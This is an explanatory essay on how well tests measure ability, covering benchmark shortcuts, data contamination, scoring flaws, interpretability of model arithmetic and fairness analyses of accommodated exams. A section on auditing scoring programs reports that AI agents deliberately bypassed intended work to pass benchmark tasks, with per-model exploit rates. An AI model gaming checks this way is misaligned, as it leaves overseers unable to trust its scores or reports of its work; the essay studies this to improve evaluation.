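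Asadi and colleagues report that a small model that cannot process images ranked first on a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, ahead of much larger models. It beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The model had been trained on thousands of similar questions from the same benchmark with the images removed. The radiologists presumably hadn't practised on such questions, so we can learn little about radiology from the comparison. But the result shows that the benchmark's questions contain enough clues for a model to reach an expert-level score without seeing the images.

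Models did worse when Asadi and colleagues told them there was no image and asked them to guess than when the researchers left out the image without saying so. An evaluator who always tells models that the image is missing may therefore underestimate how much the clues help them.

Other benchmarks pass this check easily. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on 522 visual tasks with the images and videos, and 6.6% without them. Without them, the model solved only four tasks on all three attempts, and many of its other successes were guesses between two options. It correctly answered a question about which side of a player a puck had passed on without the visual input, but got it wrong on every attempt with it. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered models' scores on the benchmark's basic questions by 34 to 61 percentage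 points.

Test designers can look for such clues before they publish. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends training a text-only model on part of the test and testing it on the rest. On a test of spatial understanding, this training raised the text-only score by 18 points. After the designers used the results to revise the test, a text-only model's score fell from 45% to 32%.

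### Changing the wording or the numbers

A model that has memorized a whole question and its answer might pass every check so far, because it may do badly when part of the question is missing. To catch this, the evaluator can change a name, a number or the order of the options so that the old answer is wrong but anyone who understood the original question could still answer correctly.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applied close variants on a larger scale. Its 544 questions come in families of four, each built around one question that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96–98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family.

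This fall is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it may seem. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time, even if all four questions are identical. The same five models reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they had the abilities but used them unreliably. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers across the benchmark involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues also chose starting questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so 86% is not an estimate of the models' reliability on easy questions in general. Consistency still matters to someone deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised, whatever the cause of the mistakes.

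Scores may fall sharply after rewording even if the original answers didn't come from shortcuts. The new version may be harder to read, or the new numbers may need longer arithmetic, much as the shuffled alphabet added counting to the letter analogies.

Evaluators can partly check whether a drop in score reflects a shortcut by measuring how much harmless changes affect scores. When Ovcharov gave the exam with five differently worded instructions, the scores of three models varied by 0.5 to 3.7 points. A 20-point drop after a change of names would be hard to explain by wording alone. If scores drop when the numbers change, the evaluator can test the arithmetic separately to see whether the model can do it.

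A more demanding design uses the logic of differential boost. The evaluator makes the same kind of change to published questions and to equally hard questions that have always been kept private. The percentages below are invented.

| Questions | Original version | Reworded version | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published before the model's training | 85 | 70 | 15 |
| Never published | 72 | 69 | 3 |

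If the new wording were the barrier, scores on the unpublished questions should also have fallen by about 15 points. The 12-point difference suggests that the model remembered some of the published questions. If scores on both sets had fallen by 15 points, memory could not explain the drop, and the evaluator would look for a barrier that the rewording had added or a clue that it had removed.

### New questions and leaked ones

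Evaluators can also write an entirely new test of the same kind. A model that has the ability should do about as well on the new questions as on the old ones, provided they are equally hard. Matching the difficulty is hard, but evaluators can check it by giving both tests to people, or to models that finished training before either test existed.

A new version of a benchmark doesn't always have fewer shortcuts. TruthfulQA originally had four options per question, and a test-taker could do well by picking the odd one out. The developers responded by cutting the options to two, but the small model trained by Chandak and colleagues still scored 83% without seeing the questions. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up selection from HellaSwag. Given only the options, the same model scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag.

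New benchmarks can also make progress look faster than it is. shash42 imagines developers who test a model on a large pool of questions and keep only the 30% it gets wrong, so that it scores zero on the finished benchmark. An equally good model that makes independent mistakes would score 70%. Real models tend to make similar mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but some of it would remain. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the best scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models became better programmers in that time, but we can't tell from the rise alone how much better.

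Researchers call it *contamination* when test questions end up in a model's training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites several reviews warning that contamination can make a model look better at new tasks than it is. The direct check is to search the training data for the questions. Developers can do this, but outsiders usually lack access, and a search for exact wording will miss translations and paraphrases.

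Outsiders can instead test whether a model remembers the questions. The Ukrainian exam had been public since July 2024, so Ovcharov hid one wrong option from each of several hundred questions and asked models to supply it. A model can't work out an examiner's invented wrong answer from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the hidden option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests that they had seen some of the questions. However, when given only the options, they did no better on the questions they seemed to remember than on the others, so memory probably doesn't explain their success at answering without seeing the question.

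Finding a question in the training data doesn't prove that the model relied on having seen it. A student who has seen a past exam may still be able to solve the problems without that help. But a correct answer to a leaked question is no longer evidence that the model can answer new ones.

### Auditing the scoring program

Even when the questions are sound, a scoring program can accept bad work or reject good work. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 programming problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a later audit of 138 of the 500, which its o3 model had not consistently solved. The audit still found problems, including tests that were too narrow or too wide. Tests that are too narrow reject correct programs, which makes a model look less able than it is.

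One simple check on a test for *agents* (models that take actions, such as running programs or making bookings) is to run an agent that does nothing and see whether it passes any tasks. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks in which do-nothing agents passed 38% of the tasks in an airline-booking test. The study found flawed tasks in seven of the ten benchmarks.

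Capable agents sometimes find and exploit such flaws themselves. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine the records of 3,810 successful attempts at tasks from five benchmarks. They counted a task as exploited if the records of any successful attempt showed the agent deliberately bypassing the intended work.

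Of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Anthropic's models passed, the share they exploited rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the share rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Some models may therefore have left a large part of a high score on this benchmark unearned, while others earned nearly all of it.

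The rates also depend heavily on the test. On Terminal-Bench, another programming benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 13% of the tasks it passed. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that o3 exploited the scoring in 30.4% of its attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. They warn that they did not run all the models under the same conditions. The newest models' rates could also have fallen less than they appear to, because a model that stops exploiting a task may fail it, and the task then drops out of the count. But on the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, the rate fell from 67% to 11%.

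The judging seems fairly reliable, though the evidence is limited. Two of the researchers independently classified 39 attempts and agreed on 31, and the language models' verdicts matched theirs on all 31. A rate of zero means that the judges confirmed no exploits, but they may have missed some.

Subtracting the exploited tasks from a model's score gives another lower bound, because the model might have solved some of them legitimately without the flaw. The evaluator can check by repairing the task and running the model again. Luo and colleagues tried this in three case studies. In one, the first repair blocked the recorded exploit but left another way to reach the same flaw, which they discovered only by giving the task to fresh agents. After the final repairs, no agent they tested reached the flaw, and they judged every new pass legitimate.

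## Examining how the answer was reached

Exploited tasks and honestly solved ones earned the same marks, so Luo and colleagues could tell them apart only by reading records of what each agent did. Psychometricians call such records *response-process evidence* and use them to check whether test-takers do the kind of thinking the test is supposed to measure.

One method is the *think-aloud* report, in which a student says what she is thinking as she works. If a question on ratios draws the comment "seven looks too big, so it must be three", the examiners know that she got the mark by elimination. But talking can change how students work, and they leave out steps that have become automatic. Eye tracking records where a student looks and for how long. A student who reads the options first and then searches the passage for matching words is probably not reading for meaning. A long look at one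 sentence is harder to interpret, because it could come from interest or confusion. Computer-based exams also keep *logs* of clicks, keystrokes and times. Logs are easy enough to collect from everyone, but they record only actions, so researchers have to infer the thinking.

### Logs from a national mathematics test

Most experiments on extra time compared scores and could not show what students did with the added minutes. In *Universal by Design*, Ogut, Yin and colleagues (2025) used logs from NAEP's 2017 mathematics test for eighth-graders. They analysed one block of 15 questions with a limit of 30 minutes, or 90 for students with an extra-time accommodation. The data cover 2,790 students with disabilities and 25,370 others.

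Of the 1,670 students with disabilities who were allowed extra time, 530 (32%) spent more than half an hour on the block. A study that counted all 1,670 as having used extra time would mostly measure the effect of being allowed it, not of using it. The National Center on Educational Outcomes (NCEO) similarly reports that relatively few eligible students took longer than usual on a different test.

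Ogut and colleagues compared students who used the extra time with those who had it but did not use it. They also compared users and non-users of three on-screen tools that were open to everyone. They ran three statistical models, which adjust in different ways for recorded differences such as sex, race, parents' education and the difficulty of the question. The table gives the range across the models, in percentage points. A positive figure means users were more likely to get a question right.

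| Feature | Students with disabilities | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time | +3.5 to +4.2 | Not analysed |
| Scratchwork (drawing or highlighting on screen) | +0.8 to +3.5 | +0.3 to +2.2 |
| Text-to-speech | −0.2 to +0.9 | −1.6 to 0 |
| Equation editor | −32 to −21 | −34 to −28 |

The difference for extra time is just over half a question out of 15. For students with disabilities, the scratchwork result was statistically significant in only one of the three models, and text-to-speech made no clear difference. Ogut and colleagues suggest that the equation editor distracts students. Distraction may partly explain the result, but the editor was available only on certain questions that required a written answer. Those questions may have been harder to answer correctly, and the analysis did not adjust for question format.

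### What students do with the extra time

Wei and Zhang (2023), in *Extended Time Accommodation and the Academic, Behavioral, and Psychological Outcomes*, studied 1,530 students with learning disabilities who took the same test. Of these, 600 had no extra time, 680 had it but did not use it, and 250 used it. The students who used it scored highest, and those who had it but did not use it scored lowest.

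Wei and Zhang also compared students who used extra time with students at the same level of mathematics who did not have it. The first group performed more actions, returned to questions more often, used the on-screen tools more, and did better on time-consuming questions. This is roughly what we would expect if extra time helps slow workers finish laborious questions. *What We are Learning from NAEP Data* (2024), an interview with Wei published by IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, describes two of these questions, one that required students to drag six numbers into place and another with eight boxes to fill in. Students with extra time did best at about 45 minutes, though they could have taken 90.

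Some students gain little from extra time because of how they work. Digital Promise's *Making Extended Time Work for All Students* (2025) reports a later analysis that grouped students with learning disabilities by how they divided their time during the test. Careful, steady workers who tended to run out of time were nearly twice as common among students with extra time. With extra time, these steady workers spent an average of 3.4 minutes longer on the test than similar students without it. Students who rushed, or who got stuck on the first few questions, spent less time on the test when they had extra time.

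None of this shows how many marks the extra time was worth, because students chose whether to use it. Suppose that the added minutes were useless, but that determined students stayed to the end and also knew more mathematics. The users would still come out ahead. The average scores reported by Ogut and colleagues, out of 25, suggest that something like this accounts for part of the gap:

- 6.57 for students who used extra time;
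- 5.84 for students with disabilities who were not allowed it;
- 5.22 for students who had it and did not use it.

Extra time that students did not use can hardly have lowered their scores, so these students were probably weaker or less engaged to begin with. Comparing them with students who used the time makes extra time look more helpful than it is. Students who used extra time outscored those who were not allowed it by about half as much, but that comparison has its own problem, because schools may give extra time to students who struggle more. Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences, and Ogut and colleagues did not adjust for earlier mathematics results or persistence.

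Suk and Park (2026), in *Causal Mediation and Functional Outcome Analysis with Process Data*, tried to separate the effect of having extra time from the effect of using it. They tracked the running scores of 4,130 students from minute 6 to minute 76 of the same NAEP block. All the students were disabled or learning English. Students with the accommodation at first fell behind those without it. The gap was widest at around 19 minutes and closed at around 60, and the small lead that followed was not statistically significant. Students who used the extra time reached fewer questions early on and caught up later, which is sensible if you know you have longer.

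Students who had extra time but did not use it moved through the questions faster than students who had none. Suk and Park suggest that having the extra time made them less anxious, or that they skimmed the test first, but the low scores in the other two studies suggest that many of them were rushing.

Suk and Park's analysis assumes that students decide within six minutes whether to use their extra time, and that the data include everything that affects both this decision and the score. The second assumption is hard to believe. Two earlier studies that Suk worked on tried to imitate an experiment using NAEP logs and found no strong evidence that using extra time raised final scores. The logs are good evidence of how students spend extra time but poor evidence of how much it raises scores. Random assignment is still the better way to measure that effect.

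### How a language model adds two numbers

Researchers can record every number an AI model computes while producing an answer, change some of them and run the model again. *Interpretability* research tries to make sense of these numbers, which is difficult because there are billions of them. Addition is a good case study because most people know the right answers and the method taught in school, and language models use a different method.

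In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a way to follow a model's computation step by step. The researchers build a "replacement model" by swapping some of the original model's components for simpler ones that imitate them, then trace which components contribute to a given answer. Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, as it added 36 and 59.

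To add 36 and 59, a pupil would add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Haiku did not carry. One set of its components estimated the size of the sum while another, in parallel, computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is 92, the nearest number that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. The method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

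Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, explain how a model can hold numbers in a form that suits this sort of calculation. They found that three language models represent a number n roughly as a point on a helix, or spiral, which nine values describe. One value grows with n. The other eight are the pairs

cos(2πn ÷ T) and sin(2πn ÷ T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

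Each pair gives the position of a hand on a clock with T marks. On the ten-mark clock, the hand points to 6 for 36 and to 9 for 59. The model adds the numbers by adding the two angles. Six-tenths of a turn plus nine-tenths is one and a half turns, so the hand ends up at 5, the last digit of the sum. On the 100-mark clock it ends up at 95, but the marks there are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error gives 94 or 96. The marks on the ten-mark clock are 36 degrees apart and much harder to confuse. The 100-mark clock therefore gives the approximate size of the sum and the ten-mark clock gives the exact last digit, much like the two parallel calculations in Haiku.

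In one model, layers 14 to 18 built the helix for the sum and layers 19 to 27 turned it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark supported this with *activation patching*, copying internal values from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. Patching gives stronger evidence than finding a helix-shaped pattern alone, because a model can contain a pattern it does not use.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Nikankin and colleagues gave a less flattering description. They looked at individual components and found a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour certain answers, such as those within some range or with a particular remainder. No single rule can add, but together they usually produce the right number. The two accounts may well describe the same mechanism at different scales.

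At least one language model does arithmetic with a mechanism more general than a list of memorised sums. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites a finding that Llama-3.1-8B uses a single base-ten mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and times of day. To find the month five months after October, for example, it uses this mechanism rather than a separate one that counts in twelves.

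When Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method is correct, but the researchers had traced a different one. Haiku presumably learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, while its own way of adding developed separately during training. People can also be wrong about their own thinking. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory rather than an observation.

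### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used stated explanations to judge correct answers on a larger scale. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "above and below". The solver sees a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. They asked three models for both the finished grid and the rule, and compared the models' responses with those of people who had done the same.

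The researchers sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that did not fit. In one puzzle, the solver had to return the colour in the middle of a row. The models received colours as code numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the least frequent codes, sorting them and returning the second smallest. For the row 2, 5, 8, this rule correctly gives 5. For the row 5, 2, 8, it still gives 5, although the middle colour is 2.

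The next table gives the results when the models received the puzzles as text and could run code. The last column is the share of correct grids that came with an unintended or wrong rule.

| Solver | Correct grids | Unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but its correct answers were less likely to rest on the idea the puzzle was testing. The size of this difference is uncertain. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human share of such rules would rise from about 7% to about 26%, close to o3's. That is unlikely, but the true share could easily be above 7%. People also saw pictures, so they could not be misled by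 code numbers, and nobody has tested what rules they would give if they saw only the numbers.

When the puzzles were presented as images, accuracy instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. The best model, o3, stated that rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. It often seems to have understood the rule but failed to apply it, partly because the models had trouble reading a grid's size from an image. Newer models have replaced all three, but accuracy alone would be no better a guide to how they reach their answers.

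### Whether a nonhuman method can be competence

Haiku's way of adding and Claude's way of finding the middle colour both differ from a person's, but only the second looks like a mistake. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the assumption that a model's solution must lack generality because it differs from ours. They judge a method by whether it is general and flexible. A model that looked up sums in a giant memorised table would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle a sum missing from the table.

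Some argue that people should be the yardstick because human thinking is the only clear example of reasoning we have and models learn from human writing. One reply is that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking but should not be a requirement. If the definition of reasoning required a brain, no experiment could show that a computer reasons.

This argument is persuasive about what competence is, but it doesn't settle how well a test can show it. Any test covers a small sample of tasks, and examiners infer the rest from their experience with people. A pupil who correctly adds a dozen pairs of two-digit numbers by carrying can almost certainly add three-digit numbers, because the steps are the same. Examiners also know which mistakes pupils make and choose questions that expose them. When a test-taker works differently, nobody knows in advance whether success on one task predicts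 success on another, or where the mistakes will be. The same dozen correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a pupil, even if the model is competent.

There is also direct evidence that models' arithmetic can fail where a person's would not. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) examines very small language models trained to add two-digit numbers. Adding one column involves two digits and possibly a carried 1, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible steps, and two-digit sums include all of them. The models still failed on three-digit sums, whereas a pupil who knew all 200 steps would add one more column in the same way. Large models do much better, but *AI-rithmetic* (2026) concludes that they too use error-prone strategies and fall well short of a simple calculator, especially beyond 50 digits. The method traced in Haiku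 suggests one reason. It needs an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum, which is easy with two digits but practically impossible with 50 unless the model repeats the process piece by piece.

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a model with 95% accuracy has completely failed to understand addition, since a child who understands it does not occasionally make 2 + 2 equal 5. This is too strong, because a child who understands addition will still make slips when adding 16-digit numbers. It matters which sums the model gets wrong. Occasional errors that become more common as the numbers get longer look like slips, but an error on 2 + 2 would be hard to reconcile with any general method.

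### Varying the task as far as the claim goes

Both sides of this dispute can accept the same check. The evaluator writes down which tasks the claim covers, varies the original task in every way that falls within that range, and sees whether the method still works. If it does, its strangeness is no reason to reject the claim, but if it fails, right answers on the original test are not enough to support the claim.

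For a claim about addition, the obvious changes are new numbers, a different order and greater length. The table shows what three methods should do.

| Change | Column by column, with carrying | Memorised table of sums | Estimate plus last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new pair of two-digit numbers | Works | Fails if the pair is missing | Works if the estimate is close enough |
| The same two numbers in reverse order | Works | Fails if the table has only one order | Works |
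| Two 50-digit numbers | Works, with some slips | Fails | Fails unless the model works in pieces |

The failure on 50-digit numbers in the last row counts against the claim that a model can add whole numbers in general. It is irrelevant if the claim is only that the model can add prices under £100, and Haiku's method is perfectly good for that.

Process evidence helps the evaluator choose which changes to make to the puzzle. An evaluator who has read Claude's rule for the middle colour knows to rearrange the colours, a change that would make no difference to a person who had understood the puzzle. An evaluator who had not read the rule might have enlarged or rotated the grid instead and missed the fault.

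Supporting a strong claim also takes many variations. If a model fails on 1% of the tasks the claim covers, it will complete 300 randomly chosen ones without a mistake about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A run of 300 without a mistake is therefore reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but only for the kinds of task the evaluator thought to include.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind with 1,600 new puzzles, each with three worked examples and ten test grids that followed the same rule. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. A pupil who solved one grid but failed the other nine would raise doubts about whether she had understood the rule.

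The 23% could have more than one explanation, however. The model got 63% of grids right. If its chance of success had been 63% on every grid, and its mistakes had been independent, it would have solved all ten for about 1% of the puzzles. So it seems to have had a dependable method for some puzzles and a partial or wrong one for many others. Some of the failures will be slips, as with the Tower of Hanoi, since one wrong cell spoils a grid. To tell slips from wrong rules, researchers could check whether the wrong grids for a puzzle all fit the same mistaken rule.

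### How far to trust process evidence from models

A model's own explanation is the easiest evidence to get of how it reached an answer, and the least reliable. Beger and colleagues found that the finished grid matched the model's stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. The explanations were therefore not random, but Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would have passed the same check, because carrying also gives 95. Explanations also vary from run to run. When Beger and colleagues gave each model the same 48 puzzles three times, its stated rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

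The steps a model writes before it answers deserve somewhat more trust than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the model reads those steps as it produces the answer. An evaluator can test whether the answer depends on the steps by changing one of them. For example, if the evaluator changes "6 + 9 = 15" to "6 + 9 = 14" in a longer addition, a model that relies on its written steps should give a different final sum. If it still gives the same answer, it may have noticed the error, or it may have been getting the answer some other way all along.

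Researchers who look inside a model don't have to rely on its own explanations, but they can still go wrong. A replacement model is an approximation and may miss something the original does. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers may read human concepts into a meaningful-looking pattern inside a network even if the pattern contributes little to what the network does. Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B's internal states grouped puzzles by the operation needed, such as recolouring or moving an object, and that this was not just because the grids looked alike. They add that they have not shown that the model uses these groupings to solve the puzzles. Showing that would require altering the internal states and checking whether the answers change as predicted.

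Researchers have traced in detail how a model adds two-digit numbers, but they have done this for few of the abilities that matter more. No one can yet do it for writing a long program or making a diagnosis. For those tasks, process evidence can suggest where a method might fail, but the evaluator still has to test the model on new tasks to find out.

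## Comparing how items and whole tests behave across groups

Tracing how test-takers reach their answers is slow, but examiners already have thousands of scored answers, and patterns in them can show whether a test works the same way for different groups. If a question is unusually hard for one group, given how well its members do on the rest of the test, it may depend on something other than the construct.

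### Differential item functioning

A low success rate alone doesn't show that a question is faulty. Students who have missed a lot of school will do badly on most mathematics questions because they know less mathematics. An analysis of *differential item functioning* (DIF) therefore compares people with similar overall scores.

Suppose examiners suspect that a long story in one mathematics question disadvantages students with dyslexia. They sort students by their score on the other questions, then count right and wrong answers to the suspect question at each score level. At the middle level, 80% of students without dyslexia and 50% of those with dyslexia get it right. The odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones, are 80 ÷ 20 = 4 for the first group and 50 ÷ 50 = 1 for the second, so the odds ratio is 4.

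The examiners then combine the score levels with the *Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio*:

α = Σ(A × D ÷ N) ÷ Σ(B × C ÷ N)

At each level, A and B are the numbers of right and wrong answers from students without dyslexia, C and D are the corresponding numbers for students with dyslexia, and N is the total. Σ means adding up the results for all the levels. This example has two levels, with 100 students from each group at each level.

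| Score level | Without dyslexia (right, wrong) | With dyslexia (right, wrong) | Odds ratio | A × D ÷ N | B × C ÷ N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 80, 20 | 50, 50 | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| High | 95, 5 | 90, 10 | 2.1 | 4.75 | 2.25 |

The combined ratio is 24.75 ÷ 7.25, or about 3.4. A ratio of 1 would mean that students from the two groups with the same overall score did equally well on the question. A ratio of 2 or more, or of a half or less, counts as a large difference by a common convention.

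A single ratio can miss a question that favours one group among weak students and the other among strong ones. Researchers can detect this with *logistic regression*, which uses a student's score and group to predict whether they answer correctly, and lets the effect of group vary with score.

Neither method explains the difference, so someone who knows the subject has to read the question and judge the cause. If the long story caused the difference, the question has a construct-irrelevant barrier. But if the question is about ratios, and many students with dyslexia missed the lessons on ratios, the difference reflects a real gap in their mathematics.

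### Measurement invariance

A test has *measurement invariance* if people with the same underlying ability have the same chance of each result, whatever their group. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving human tests to AI systems, writes the condition as

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where X is the observed score, ξ is the true level of the ability, g is the group and F gives the probability of each score. In other words, once we know how good a student is at mathematics, learning that she has dyslexia should not change our prediction of her answers. DIF analysis checks this one question at a time, with the score on the test standing in for the true ability, which nobody can observe.

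Researchers often check a whole test with *factor analysis*. They look at which questions people tend to get right or wrong together, and estimate how many underlying abilities, or *factors*, would explain the pattern. On a mathematics test, algebra questions might form one factor and geometry questions another. If the same factors appear among students who heard the test read aloud, and each question depends on its factor as strongly as it does for other students, the accommodation probably hasn't changed the test's structure.

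The scores may still not be comparable. If small print lowers the score of every student in a group by the same number of marks on each section, the section scores will correlate exactly as they would have in large print. Researchers also have to check that students of the same ability get the same marks in both groups.

### Results for accommodated tests

In the 1990s NAEP tested some samples of schoolchildren with accommodations and others without, so researchers could compare how the questions worked. The National Research Council's *Effects of Accommodations on Test Performance* (2002) reports that in fourth-grade science, 37% of the questions showed DIF between accommodated students and those tested without accommodations. Accommodated students found these questions harder than their overall performance would suggest. Only 10% of the questions showed DIF between Black and white students.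 In twelfth-grade science the two figures were 28% and 12%.

Checks on the whole test were more reassuring. The researchers used *item response theory* models, which estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. They compared how well a model fitted the sample that allowed accommodations and the sample that did not. As a baseline, they also split one sample in half at random, and the two halves differed from each other more often than the two samples did. This is consistent with the DIF results, because accommodated students were a small part of their sample and could have answered quite differently without much effect on the overall fit.

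The DIF results can't show that the accommodations changed the questions. The accommodated students also had disabilities or were learning English, and might have found the same questions hard without any accommodation. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign similar students to take the test with or without accommodations.

Earlier work on admissions tests found fewer problems. In the 1980s Bennett, Rock and Kaplan compared nine groups of disabled SAT candidates with other candidates and found little sign that whole types of question behaved differently, although some individual questions did, most seriously in the Braille edition. Factor analyses from the same programme found broadly similar structures for disabled and nondisabled candidates on the SAT and on the GRE's verbal and quantitative sections, but the GRE's analytical section was less cohesive.

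Later studies of reading tests presented in large print, Braille, short segments, and audio had mixed results. Small samples may be part of the reason, since they make all of these analyses less reliable.

If 50 students take a test in Braille and half of them get a question right, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. If researchers then sort the 50 into five score levels of ten students each, the margin at each level is about 31 points, so they could be confident that a question was unfair only if it was very unfair.

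Researchers can enlarge the sample by pooling students with different disabilities, but this may dilute the effect they are looking for. Suppose a diagram lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points for students with low vision, who make up a tenth of the pooled group. The pooled group's rate falls by only 3 points, and the question looks fair.

### People and chatbots on the same exam

Researchers have recently begun to treat chatbots as a group of test-takers. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) gave two tests to six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ran each chatbot 20 times. The tests were a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 high school students and a 40-question section of a university entrance exam taken by over 4,800 candidates.

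In chemistry the averages were close, at about 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, but the two groups often succeeded on different questions.

| Chemistry question | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Following a solution's concentration through several steps | 43% | 92% |
| Applying the conservation of matter | 48% | 98% |
| Interpreting diagrams or symbols for particles in a solution | 92% | 48% |
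| Comparing gas volumes, with a key assumption only implied | 78% | 37% |

Logistic regression flagged ten questions in each exam. Two chemistry experts read the flagged questions and concluded that the chatbots were strong where they could apply a formal rule, while students did better where they had to interpret a picture or a subtle phrase, or do a long calculation without mistakes. The experts knew which group each question favoured and did not examine the unflagged questions for comparison, so their explanation is a reasonable hypothesis that needs testing. If they are right, a chatbot that scores 76% in chemistry has different strengths from a student with the same score.

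The Mantel–Haenszel results are harder to accept. That method flagged 46 of the 62 questions, and for all 20 questions that both methods flagged, the published tables give opposite results for which group is favoured. For example, the question about particles in a solution is listed as favouring chatbots. A reversal this consistent looks like a labelling mistake. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat the disagreement as noise and rely on the logistic results, which agree with the raw scores in chemistry.

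They also ran a placebo test 50 times, each time replacing the chatbots with a random sample of people. Logistic regression flagged no entrance exam questions and only a few chemistry questions, mostly ones that had little connection with the rest of the test. This is good evidence that the method works on people, but weaker evidence that it works on chatbots, because 20 runs of one chatbot will produce much more similar answers than 20 randomly chosen students.

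Physics studies have found the same kind of mismatch. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's average score was close to that of high school students, but it was more consistently right or wrong on particular questions than they were. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compares two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, with 267 first-year physics students on 21 questions about relative motion and finds pronounced differences on five.

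These differences matter most to anyone who wants to try out exam questions on models instead of pupils. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) tested 18 models, partly on NAEP questions, and found none reliable enough for this. Models can often put questions in roughly the right order of difficulty. But *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study of 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil in which ten models consistently underestimated how hard the questions were.

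Changing the language of a test can also change how its questions behave for models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares results in English and other languages. An average of 48% of questions showed DIF on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 32% did on MMLU. Across both benchmarks, the typical shift was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. Translated tests are a common accommodation for pupils still learning English, and this result is a reason to check the individual questions as well as the average.

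Sometimes a whole test does not measure in models what it measures in people. In 2023 Dorner and colleagues gave three language models a questionnaire that measures five personality traits in people. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, and their answers did not form the five factors. The scores were still acceptably consistent by a standard measure, but there was little reason to call them measurements of personality.

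### Benchmarks that share a label

Comparing whole benchmarks can help show what each one measures. Psychometricians expect tests of the same construct to rank test-takers similarly (*convergent validity*) and tests of different constructs to agree less (*discriminant validity*). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked both by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They set aside eight benchmarks, four because the models scored too similarly and four because of formatting problems.

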